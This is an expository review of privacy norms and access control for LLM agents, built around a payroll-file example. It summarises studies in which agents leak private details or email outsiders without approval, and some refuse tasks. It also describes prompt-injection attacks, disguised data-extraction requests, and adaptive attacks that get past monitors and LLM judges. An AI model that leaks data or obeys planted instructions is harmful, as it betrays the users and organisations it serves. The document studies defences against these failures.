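Punishment is a doubtful tool for language-model agents. It deters only agents that weigh the penalty against the gain, so it wouldn't prevent a violation caused by misreading an email. Practical responses, such as withdrawing a permission or warning the people affected, are probably more useful. Any response also depends on detecting the violation, which requires records. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that these records can themselves invade privacy. For example, a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

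### Duties that arise from a violation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version writes O(p) for "it ought to be that p" and includes two principles that look harmless:

- If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Let p mean that the salary file reaches nobody who shouldn't have it, and let q mean that the agent sends the staff no breach notice. The office has three rules, and then something goes wrong:

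| In words | In the logic |
|---|---|
| The file ought to stay out of the wrong hands. | O(p) |
| It ought to be that if the file stays safe, the agent raises no false alarm. | O(p ⇒ q) |
| If the file gets out, the agent ought to notify the staff. | ¬p ⇒ O(¬q) |
| The file has got out. | ¬p |

The first principle combines the top two lines into O(q), so the agent ought to send no notice. The bottom two lines give O(¬q), so it ought to send one. The second principle rules out having both, so the rules contradict each other, even though any office manager would accept all of them. Anything follows from a contradiction in this logic, so the rules would give a monitor using it no guidance once the agent had broken one of them.

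*Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) gives the general form of this derivation, known as the Chisholm paradox. Writing both conditionals the same way doesn't solve the paradox, because it makes one of the office's rules redundant. If the rule about false alarms becomes p ⇒ O(q), the leak alone makes it true, since this logic counts any conditional with a false first half as true. If the rule about notices becomes O(¬p ⇒ ¬q), it follows from O(p), and so does O(¬p ⇒ q).

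Adding times helps in this case, because the agent must not send a notice before a leak but must send one afterwards. Times don't help if the violation and the duty occur at the same time. Suppose the agent must not send a file to a stranger, but if it does, it ought to encrypt the file. Sending the file encrypted is still sending it, so in standard deontic logic a duty to send it encrypted implies a duty to send it.

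Braga and colleagues avoid the contradiction by modelling each norm as a separate point in a structure that ranks norms by precedence, rather than as a sentence that is true or false. The system's behaviour either complies with a norm or doesn't.

### Contextual integrity

Deontic logic deals with obligations of every kind. For information, the most influential account of which norms apply is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the social context in which it takes place. Five parameters describe a flow:

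| Parameter | In the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Sender | the office, through its agent |
| Recipient | the payroll firm |
| Data subject, the person whom the information is about | each employee |
| Information type | salaries |
| Transmission principle, the terms on which the information may flow | on payroll day, at the HR manager's request |

(The data subject is different from the subject in an access-control model, which here is the agent.)

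Changing a single parameter can make a flow inappropriate. For instance, Cleo may ask the agent for her own salary but not for a colleague's. The sender, recipient and type of information are the same, and only the data subject differs. With one label on the whole salary file, the system can't allow the first request and refuse the second.

The theory also has a way to criticise the norms themselves. When a new practice conflicts with an established norm, Nissenbaum asks whether the norm is worth defending. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) summarise her criteria in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* as the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context.

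### The payroll rule as a norm

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta et al., 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, expresses part of the theory in temporal logic. Its norms are either positive, allowing a flow of information, or negative, restricting one. For each piece of information in a message, the flow must be allowed by at least one positive norm and satisfy every negative norm.

In this style, the office can write a positive norm for a message from agent g to recipient r that contains information of type t about person q:

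inrole(g, payroll agent) ∧ inrole(r, payroll firm) ∧ inrole(q, employee) ∧ t = salary ∧ payday ∧ (¬sent S asked)

The symbol S means "since". The last condition holds if the HR manager asked at some earlier moment and the agent hasn't sent the file since then, so each request authorises one transfer. The clause about web pages becomes a negative norm:

t = salary → ¬P web

Here P means "at some time in the past", so an agent that has read a web page may not send salaries. Both norms only restrict what the agent may send. The duty to send the file looks forward in time:

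(asked ∧ payday) → (payday U (payday ∧ sent))

With U for "until", this requires the agent to send the file before payroll day ends. Finally, the office can add a duty that arises from a violation, where F means "at some time in the future":

leaked(q) → F told(q)

As this last norm is written, nobody could ever show that the agent had broken it, because the agent might still tell Cleo tomorrow. The norm needs a deadline, like the one on the duty to send the file.

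Barth and colleagues compared their norms with role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to job roles, and with two languages for privacy policies, EPAL and P3P. They emphasised that their norms cover whom the information is about, how it travels, and what people did before or must do later. They found that these norms could express many ideas in US privacy laws, including HIPAA, the law on health records. Questions such as whether an action complies, and what it commits somebody to do later, then become standard temporal-logic problems that existing procedures can solve.

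Attribute-based rules come closer to these norms than RBAC does, especially if the attributes record history:

| What the office wants | Fixed labels | Attributes and history | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the payroll firm receives the file | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent sends it only on payroll day, when asked | no | yes | yes |
| Cleo can see only her own salary | if each salary has its own label | if each salary has an attribute for its data subject | yes |
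| The agent does send the file when asked | no | no | yes |
| After a leak, the agent tells the people affected | no | no | yes |

For permissions, norms add little that a good attribute rule couldn't express, although the five parameters make it harder to forget the data subject. Norms add more in the last two rows, where the agent has duties whether or not it asks for anything. Usage control also has obligations, but those are mainly things that somebody must do to get or keep access.

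The table covers what each method can express, not what it can enforce. A monitor can block a transfer, but it can't make a language model start one. If the file hasn't gone out shortly before midnight, the monitor can alert the HR manager.

### Norms compiled into a checker

An office can translate its norms into rules for a program to enforce, or it can give them to the agent to interpret. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) did the former. They translated users' expectations about privacy into Datalog, the language that FORGE's policies use, so that a program could verify each flow. This approach regiments the norms, meaning that the program prevents the agent from breaking them.

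*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) places a checker of this kind between a language model and an organisation's documents. Someone accountable for the policy assigns each document a label giving its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. For records about individuals, the checker also looks for a recorded relationship, so that doctors can open only their own patients' charts. It ignores the wording of the request, so rephrasing cannot widen access.

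The checker records a transmission principle for each document but doesn't evaluate it. Thornton and colleagues use roles and relationships in its place. The checker couldn't enforce the payroll norm, because its inputs include neither the date nor the HR manager's request. In practice, the checker is a small attribute-based system that uses vocabulary from contextual integrity.

They tested it on 24 invented people who each requested 105 invented documents, most of them clinical. With labels written by a person, the checker followed the policy in all 2,520 cases, as a correct program should. Then they had six language models write the labels instead, one of them in two configurations:

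| Measure | Range over the seven configurations |
|---|---|
| Documents with the right sensitivity | 78–86% |
| Documents with exactly the right list of roles | 23–80% |
| Forbidden requests that the checker allowed | 9–64 |
| Permitted requests that the checker refused | 26–100 |
| Decisions that changed when the model labelled everything five times | 13–124 |

A document's contents are good evidence of how sensitive it is, but someone still has to decide who should receive it. Thornton and colleagues had only one person's labels for comparison, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable. That doesn't explain the last row, where each model gave different answers for identical documents. Taking a majority vote over the five attempts didn't reliably help.

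The models also judged 214 flows from court cases about HIPAA, without a checker. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the court-based answer 87.8% of the time. But only 20 of the flows were illegal, and it allowed 11 of them.

### Norms that an agent interprets

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Agent Access Control, which would judge each request in context. One part evaluates who is asking, their relationship to the agent, the setting, the purpose, and the applicable legal and cultural norms. The other shapes the answer by leaving out details, masking names or paraphrasing. In the paper's example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of the quarterly financial report. The manager gets figures and client names, and the analyst gets an overview without them.

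This is more flexible than allowing or refusing a request, but it also requires the office to trust the system to redact the right things. Li and colleagues describe access control as a cognitive ability of the agent, but they argue that a separate engine should carry it out, because prompt injection can mislead the agent's main model. The engine would combine a neural network with formal rules. They haven't built it, and the paper reports no tests.

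Other researchers have measured how well agents follow unwritten norms. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages, a to-do list and three other apps. Nobody attacks the agent. Each task in their benchmark, AgentCIBench, has a recipient, a list of items that the agent's message must include, and a list of items that it must leave out. An agent can avoid leaks by refusing to work, so they also calculated the leakage rate among the runs in which it didn't refuse:

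engaged leakage = leakage / (1 − refusal rate).

Five of the agents show the range:

| Agent | Included all required items | Leaked | Refused | Engaged leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

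The most helpful agent in the test also leaked the most, so skill at a task is a poor guide to discretion. The absolute rates are much less informative, because Goel and Gurevych generated the tasks with a search that favoured those in which other models finished the job and leaked something. They advise using the figures only to compare agents.

Some of the norms are also debatable. In one run, a user asks the agent to check the to-do list and send a colleague "a quick message with the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sends all twelve unfinished items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner, and the benchmark counts this as a leak. Most people would have left out the vet, but the agent did what the request literally asked.

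A specific reminder, which required three of the agents to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, cut their average engaged leakage from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of tasks with all the required items from 63.2% to 86.3%. But a separate model that censored each draft without access to the task removed so much that this share fell to 22.5%.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving email, calendars and notes. Every sensitive fact has a list of the people who may know it, which the agent can't see and has to infer from the situation. Without special help, agents avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but a sequence is leak-free only if every task in it is. If leaks in different tasks were independent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the agents, would get through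 about 51% of six-task sequences without a leak (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51). It got through 52.9% of the benchmark's sequences without one.

A general instruction to protect the user's privacy barely helped, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with it. This seems to conflict with the results from AgentCIBench, but the reminders there told the agent what to consider. PrivacyFlow, the researchers' own method, goes further in that direction. Before the agent acts, it has to:

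1. list each piece of information that it plans to use, with its source and purpose;
2. work out what each recipient could infer from it, given what they already know;
3. compare each flow with the norms of the context that the information came from;
4. carry out the plan, revise it, abandon it or ask the user.

The second step is there for cases like a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" and so revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. The results were:

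| Model | Sequences without a leak: alone | With PrivacyFlow | Task score: alone | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 | 0.766 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.902 | 0.716 |

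Every model improved a great deal but still leaked in at least 18% of the sequences. No program enforces the approved plan, so the agent can misjudge the norms while planning or depart from a good plan afterwards. In a sample of 200 failures with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 90% began in the initial risk assessment or the planning. The most common mistake was including more detail than the task needed, such as a full address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode.

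PrivacyFlow can also ask the user to decide, which GPT-5.4 did in 89.4% of the tasks. If each approval counts as permission, 98.2% of GPT-5.4's sequences pass a combined test of privacy and usefulness, compared with 69.9% if approvals don't count. But the user was played by another language model, which approved nearly everything, and a real person would soon tire of the questions.

Agents follow a norm more often when someone states it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague makes two requests, one the user has authorised and one that involves writing to an outsider without approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. An agent's compliance with the same norm therefore depends heavily on how clearly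 someone has expressed it, a dependence that Nicholls's C(s, n) cannot represent.

### Can an agent always misjudge the context?

More capable models may leak less than these, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some errors would remain however good the model was. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if that is true and not otherwise, but if it has no way to check, it receives the same email in both cases.

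Their proof makes this general. Let w₁ be a state of the world in which an action is appropriate and w₂ one in which it isn't, and suppose that everything the agent can observe, including the results of any checks, is the same in both. The agent must then act with the same probability p in each. It wrongly refuses in w₁ with probability 1 − p and wrongly acts in w₂ with probability p, and

(1 − p) + p = 1.

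Making one error less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount. The same tradeoff applies to a language model, a clerk or a fixed rule given the same email. For a fixed rule, p is either 0 or 1.

The best reply, which also appears in the paper, is that the theorem doesn't show that two such states always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. If the head of department approves refunds in a system that the agent can consult, the agent can tell a true email from a false one. It can also verify the conditions of the office's payroll rule, as long as the HR manager's request arrives through a login and the date comes from a protected clock. The word "always" in the paper's title therefore overstates the result.

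Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that people can invent new contexts without limit, while each method of verification covers only some of them. They are probably right about an agent that handles all of someone's correspondence. Many claims in an inbox are about what would be good for the user, and no signature can prove those. An office can still verify the facts behind its few most dangerous actions and use outside checks to limit the damage from its other actions.

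It can also compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If a wrong payment would cost £50,000 and a wrong refusal £20, refusing is cheaper whenever more than about one request in 2,500 is false. But that share is hard to estimate because attackers can send as many false requests as they like.

### Who changes the norms?

Verification is easier when the norms are fixed in advance, but Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that fixing them defeats the purpose of contextual integrity. Building on earlier work by Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu, they object to tools that protect what people type into chatbots by taking norms from laws, surveys or the developers' own judgement and applying them mechanically. Laws don't always match what people consider right, and a survey of individual preferences can miss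 interests that people share. Nissenbaum's theory was supposed to be a way to judge whether a flow serves the people and purposes involved, and a list of approved flows can't show that.

The payroll norm has this weakness. Suppose Cleo is renting a flat and wants the agent to confirm her salary to the landlord. Hardly anyone would call the disclosure a breach of her privacy, but the norm forbids it because the landlord isn't the payroll firm.

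Shvartzshnaider and colleagues designed their system for changing expectations and based its rules on what users currently consider appropriate. The rules therefore keep up with opinion, but opinion can be mistaken about which flows are justified. Michael Tschantz and Nissenbaum later led a project on these questions. The project's report, CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023), describes progress on enforcing norms and on deriving them from a context's purpose, but concludes that researchers still need to work out how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

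The objection is strongest against an office that writes its norms once and never reviews them. A checker needs a definite norm when it decides, but the office can change that norm later. However, a checker can't recognise a good exception that nobody has written down. An agent that interprets norms might see that Cleo's request is reasonable, and it could ask the HR manager to approve the message to her landlord. The agent would only suggest the exception, and the HR manager would decide whether to make it.

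## Can context enter through controlled exceptions to fixed labels?

Cleo's message to her landlord needs an exception to the labels, because the payroll firm's channel is the only outside channel the salary file may go to. The payroll rule doesn't need an exception if that channel has the same label as the file, because the labels then already allow the transfer and the office only has to narrow that permission.

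To narrow a permission, the office requires both that the labels allow an action and that a judgement about the context supports it. Every action still satisfies the label rules, so the flow proof holds however bad the judgement is. To make an exception, the office accepts an action if either the labels allow it or the judgement supports it. A bad judgement can then release a secret that the labels would have protected, so the office needs some way to limit the damage.

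### A language model that approves messages

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, let a language model make the exceptions. Their system, FlowSeal, protects private records that a personal assistant can read from outsiders who try to extract them, often by disguising the request as ordinary shared work. It uses three labels: a top one for protected records, a middle one for the agent's working memory, and a bottom one for outside recipients. Software outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Content c may go to destination d only if

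λ(d) ≥ λ(c) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The function declassify calls a second language model, which receives the protected records and the proposed message but not the conversation that led to it. It answers SAFE if the message reveals nothing from the records, and BLOCKED otherwise. The owner of the records can also consent to a release, which raises the recipient's label for those records. (The middle label never changes a decision, because every outside recipient is at the top or the bottom, so two labels would have been enough.)

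Shim and colleagues prove that no series of actions can send content derived from a protected record to a bottom-level recipient "unless declassify(c, d) erroneously returns SAFE". Such content has a label above the bottom, so the first condition fails and the message can pass only if the checker approves it. The theorem's exception therefore covers every leak that could pass through the interceptor, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the checker.

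The checker did well in tests. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. Against a request disguised as shared editing, it leaked 0.5%, compared with 52.2% for an earlier defence that gave the agent strict written rules about consent. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% achieved with the best of five other defences. Removing one part at a time gave these results for the same attack:

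| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No guidance in the agent's prompt | 8.8% | 74.4% |

In these tests, every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent, so the checker provided most of the protection and all of the usefulness. The 1.3% leak rate is odd, because a checker that always refuses can't wrongly approve anything. Either some information leaked by a route the interceptor didn't cover, or the language model that scored the leaks made mistakes.

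The last row matters more. Shim and colleagues describe the guidance in the prompt as a convenience that security doesn't depend on, and it doesn't appear in the theorem. But removing it multiplied the leaks by more than 17. A likely reason is that an agent without guidance writes more messages that reveal something, which gives the checker more chances to miss one. Retries have a similar effect, because the agent rewrites a refused message and tries again. If the checker misses 3% of bad drafts and its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of ten bad drafts gets past it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

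The known failures include paraphrases that the checker didn't recognise and a health detail that nobody had registered as a protected record. FlowSeal also withholds too much. When the researchers told owners to consent if asked, it disclosed only 32.7% of the records it should have, while the other defences disclosed between 61% and 86%. This was mostly because FlowSeal's agents asked for consent less often.

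### Limiting what the judge can release

Security researchers hold exceptions to a stricter standard than a low error rate, called robust declassification. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) explains it as the requirement that an attacker who interferes with a system learns no more than one who only watches. A program fails this requirement if it publishes p = u × s, where s is secret and u comes from an untrusted source. When u is 0, a passive observer learns nothing about s, but an attacker who sets u to 1 learns s. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) requires that attackers influence neither the decision to disclose nor the choice of what to disclose.

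FlowSeal doesn't meet this standard. Its checker never reads the attacker's messages, which is an improvement on asking the agent itself, but it reads a draft that those messages influence. An attacker may get a draft that passes by changing the request.

Other designs give the judge less power. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a model can only block a release or refer it to someone else. This is the L ∧ J arrangement, so a mistaken model can hold up legitimate work but can't release a secret by itself. Each release covers one sender, one destination and one exact payload, and can be used only once.

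*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose a release, but ordinary code has to convert the proposal into a standard form, check it, and issue permission for one destination field. The code accepts narrow values such as a time interval or an approval number, much like the typed answers in FIDES, and treats general prose explanations only as data. An attacker could still influence which valid value the model proposes.

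In APPA, the judge can approve an exception, but only within a mandate that the operator registered beforehand. The judge rules on one exact call, and the agent can't alter the call afterwards or reuse the ruling. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even an attacker who controls everything in the prompt can't obtain a release outside the mandate. This guarantee is weak if the mandate is broad, so the office has to decide how much it could bear to lose if the judge approved everything.

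### Holding an action back until there is more evidence

A judge also does better with more evidence. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a software project from an online guide. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Refusing would break many legitimate set-ups, but allowing it might leave malicious code in the project. The judge can recognize a malicious hook only when it runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger.

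Their monitor, Kairos, can delay the decision. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and its files and network requests reach the outside only through the monitor, whether a tool or a script produced them. The monitor puts each proposed action through three tests:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or command, came from a trusted source, and the data's sensitivity label is within the recipient's clearance, the monitor releases it.
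3. Otherwise, the monitor defers the action to an oracle, which may be a person or a language model.

Where possible, the agent keeps working while an action is deferred. The monitor applies a deferred file change to a temporary copy, and holds a deferred request while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. The monitor can't postpone a request whose answer the agent needs, so the oracle must decide it immediately. Before any deferred action becomes irreversible, the oracle reviews it using the user's task, the source of each value and the record of what the agent has done. If the oracle refuses, the monitor discards the held changes and tells the agent.

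Three guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely: every outside action passes the monitor, none becomes irreversible before release, and nobody outside sees a refused action. These guarantees depend on the virtual machine having no other exits and on the monitor working. The monitor could still release the wrong actions.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos with models from 2024 and 2025:

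| Benchmark | Successful attacks: no defence | Successful attacks: Kairos | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | Tasks completed without attacks: Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, where the attacker rewrites its text to beat the defence | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

When the monitor refused every action it would have deferred to the oracle, the agent completed only 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, with no measurable change in successful attacks. The oracle therefore recovered about half of the agent's work with little loss of security. It had few decisions to make because the policy released 83% of the actions directly in runs without an attack.

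Kairos used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is trivial compared with the time a language model takes to answer. Holding an action does more harm when later steps depend on it. On AgentDyn's tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usual success rate after one hold but only 62% after two or more.

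The benchmarks simulate their tools, so these attack results come from an adapter rather than from the virtual machine. The test policies contained no rules that refused an action outright. Hempel and colleagues left such rules out to avoid building knowledge of the attacks into the defence, but in practice they are what limit the oracle, which can release any action the policy defers but cannot override a refusal. The adaptive attacks that succeeded mostly involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

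Kairos also traces data by matching text, ignoring only spaces and capital letters. It safely defers the action if it fails to recognise a trusted value, but it may release a secret it fails to recognise. An agent that turned Cleo's salary from "£52,400" into "about fifty-two thousand" could send it to a recipient named in the task without triggering the sensitivity check. The researchers assume that agents don't disguise data deliberately, but an ordinary summary can have the same effect.

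### Authority as a set of effects

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, make permission depend on what an action does instead of which tool performs it. Their model, AGAC, short for Agentic Access Control, starts from *effects*. An effect has an action, a resource and, where they apply, recipients and an amount. Sending the payroll is the effect disclose(salary file → payroll firm). Three further definitions carry most of the model:

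- A *grant* γ gives an agent authority for one task before the work starts. It includes a set C of permitted effects, obligations O that someone must meet first, rules X about which sources may settle open choices, and validity conditions Δ such as dates and limits on use.
- An *effect contract* κ(c) is a signed list that covers every effect a tool call c could have, including effects on third parties.
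- A *label* λ(v) records where a value v came from as well as its confidentiality and integrity, and carries over to anything derived from v.

Let π be the agent's plan, which is a list of calls, and let σ be the record of limits used so far. Write Ê(π) for all the effects in the contracts of those calls. Then

Permit(π, γ, σ) ⇔ Ê(π) ⊆ C ∧ (κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c in π) ∧ O is met ∧ λ permits the flows ∧ the limits in σ hold.

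The first two conditions are equivalent for a fixed plan, because a union of sets lies inside C exactly when each set does, but the monitor applies them at different times. It uses the first to check whether the plan fits the grant, and checks the second again as each call runs, because the agent may have changed its plan or someone may have changed the tool.

Wei and Xiong's printed condition does not include X or Δ, but a later definition requires permitted effects to satisfy them too. The payroll rule depends on this requirement because the date belongs in Δ.

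### Why planted text can't widen a grant

Suppose that an agent reads a planted command and, as a result, makes a call c that has an effect e.

1. The monitor allowed the call, so κ(c) ⊆ C.
2. The contract covers everything the call can do, so e ∈ κ(c).
3. Therefore e ∈ C.

The planted text may have changed which call the agent made, but it couldn't change C or κ, because the monitor accepts only grants and contracts with valid signatures. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its calls, so it holds even for an agent that obeys every command it reads.

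The text can still influence choices that the grant leaves open. In an example from Wei and Xiong, an agent is allowed to send a summary to Alice, and a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The monitor blocks the copy to Bob if the email tool's contract distinguishes between recipients. If the grant had named both Alice and Bob, the document could have led the agent to choose Bob. Even a grant that fixes every argument leaves the agent free to stop early or change the order of its calls. Planted text could also put false figures into the summary, because the theorem limits the effects of sending the summary but doesn't guarantee that its contents are true.

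Wei and Xiong prove four other results:

- If every contract is complete and every effect passes a monitor, no effect outside the grant can occur.
- An agent that passes on part of its grant can remove effects and add conditions, but can't do the reverse.
- If software reserves each use of a limited permission before acting, in one indivisible step, the total stays within the limit even when several agents act at once. This rules out a double payroll transfer.
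- When a call passes through several systems, no restriction disappears if each system preserves the meaning of the labels and conditions it receives.

The limit in the third result applies to each grant separately. An attacker who obtained ten grants, each allowing one transfer, could make ten transfers, so the office also needs a limit across tasks.

These results rest on assumptions that are hard to meet. Nobody may forge a grant or contract, every effect must pass a monitor, and the record of limits must stay available. The contracts must also be complete, which an office often can't verify for another company's service. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee without anyone noticing. They cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% of them offered tools with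 no authentication, so signed contracts for most tools are a long way off.

Wei and Xiong haven't measured AGAC in a deployment. They define six measures and six test tasks but report no results from them, so AGAC has no figures to compare with FlowSeal's leaks or Kairos's lost tasks.

### Combining models that fail differently

AGAC brings several older models under one condition. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrive at a similar recommendation from a review of 89 sources. They conclude that no classical model fits agents and that "each fails in an instructive way", so systems should use each one for the part it does well:

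| Model | Good for | Weakness with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | broad entitlements | too coarse for a single call |
| Attributes | the circumstances of a call | depends on who supplies the attributes |
| Relationships, such as ownership | access within teams | can't judge a sequence of steps |
| Capabilities, unforgeable references that carry permissions | passing on limited authority | one for a whole email service allows too much |
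| Labels | keeping private or untrusted data away from sensitive actions | can't vary with the date or the request |

(The weakness for labels comes from the payroll example.)

Models with different weaknesses are worth combining, but the benefit depends on how the office combines them. If a call must pass every check, one check can block a call that another wrongly approved, but the wrong refusals add up. Three checks that each refuse 5% of legitimate calls would together refuse about 14%, if their mistakes are independent. If a call needs to pass only one check, a wrong approval from any of them lets it through. Two models that read the same faulty clock will make the same mistake, even if their rules differ.

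Surapani and colleagues point out that a check close to the language model has information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one at the file or service is harder to bypass but often has only a login to go on. AGAC sends the grant's conditions along with the call, so that the last check is hard to bypass and also has information about the task. The survey's combination of separate policies would be easier to build from existing products, but Surapani and colleagues warn that those policies could become opaque and slow. AGAC's single condition is easier to reason about, but it needs contracts that hardly any tools have.

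Neither paper lets a model's judgement replace a fixed rule. In the survey, a risk score may lead to extra checks on a permitted action, but it can't authorise one that a rule forbids.

### The salary file under a combined design

The salary file, the payroll channel and the agent's payroll session can have the label C and high integrity, while every other outside channel has the label A. Web pages, incoming emails and browsing sessions have low integrity. With these fixed labels, the file can leave only through the payroll channel and, as with the separate sessions earlier, web pages cannot influence what goes through it.

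The office narrows what the labels allow with a grant for one task:

- *Permitted effects:* read(salary file) and disclose(salary file → payroll firm).
- *Obligation:* the HR manager has asked for the transfer.
- *Validity:* payroll day, one transfer.
- *Sources:* only the office's supplier register may provide the firm's address.

The HR manager logs in and signs the request, and a protected clock and calendar certify the date. Whoever runs the email tool signs a contract that specifies the recipient of each call, because the monitor would refuse a contract that only stated "sends email to somebody". The software attaches the original file, so the agent can't change the figures.

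| Attempt | Labels | Grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll day, HR manager has asked | allow | allow | sent |
| Payroll day, nobody has asked | allow | refuse | not sent |
| Another day, HR manager has asked | allow | refuse | not sent |
| Second transfer on the same request | allow | refuse | not sent |
| File to any other outside address | refuse | refuse | not sent |
| Browsing session tries the payroll channel | refuse | refuse | not sent |

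No language model makes any of the decisions in this table, so a persuasive email cannot change them. If the clock is wrong or somebody steals the HR manager's login, the file may go out at the wrong time, but it still goes to the payroll firm. If a grant names a stranger, the labels block the transfer, and if an administrator mistakenly gives a stranger's channel label C, the grant blocks it. The file can reach a stranger only if both the grant and the label are wrong, or if the monitor fails.

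The message to Cleo's landlord is different because the labels block it and the grant doesn't cover it. The office could add a small trusted program that is allowed to send one employee's salary to one address, once per request. Cleo logs in, enters the landlord's address and explains what she needs. A language model judges whether her explanation calls for confirming her salary. If it does, the program looks up the salary linked to her login and sends only that figure.

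If the judge wrongly refuses, Cleo has to ask the HR manager. If it wrongly approves, one salary figure goes to an address that Cleo entered herself. The judge can't choose another employee's salary or another address, because its answer determines neither. Someone who stole Cleo's login could still misuse the program, but the office could guard against that by requiring the HR manager's approval. If the same judge had FlowSeal's power to approve any message, one wrong answer could release everyone's salary.
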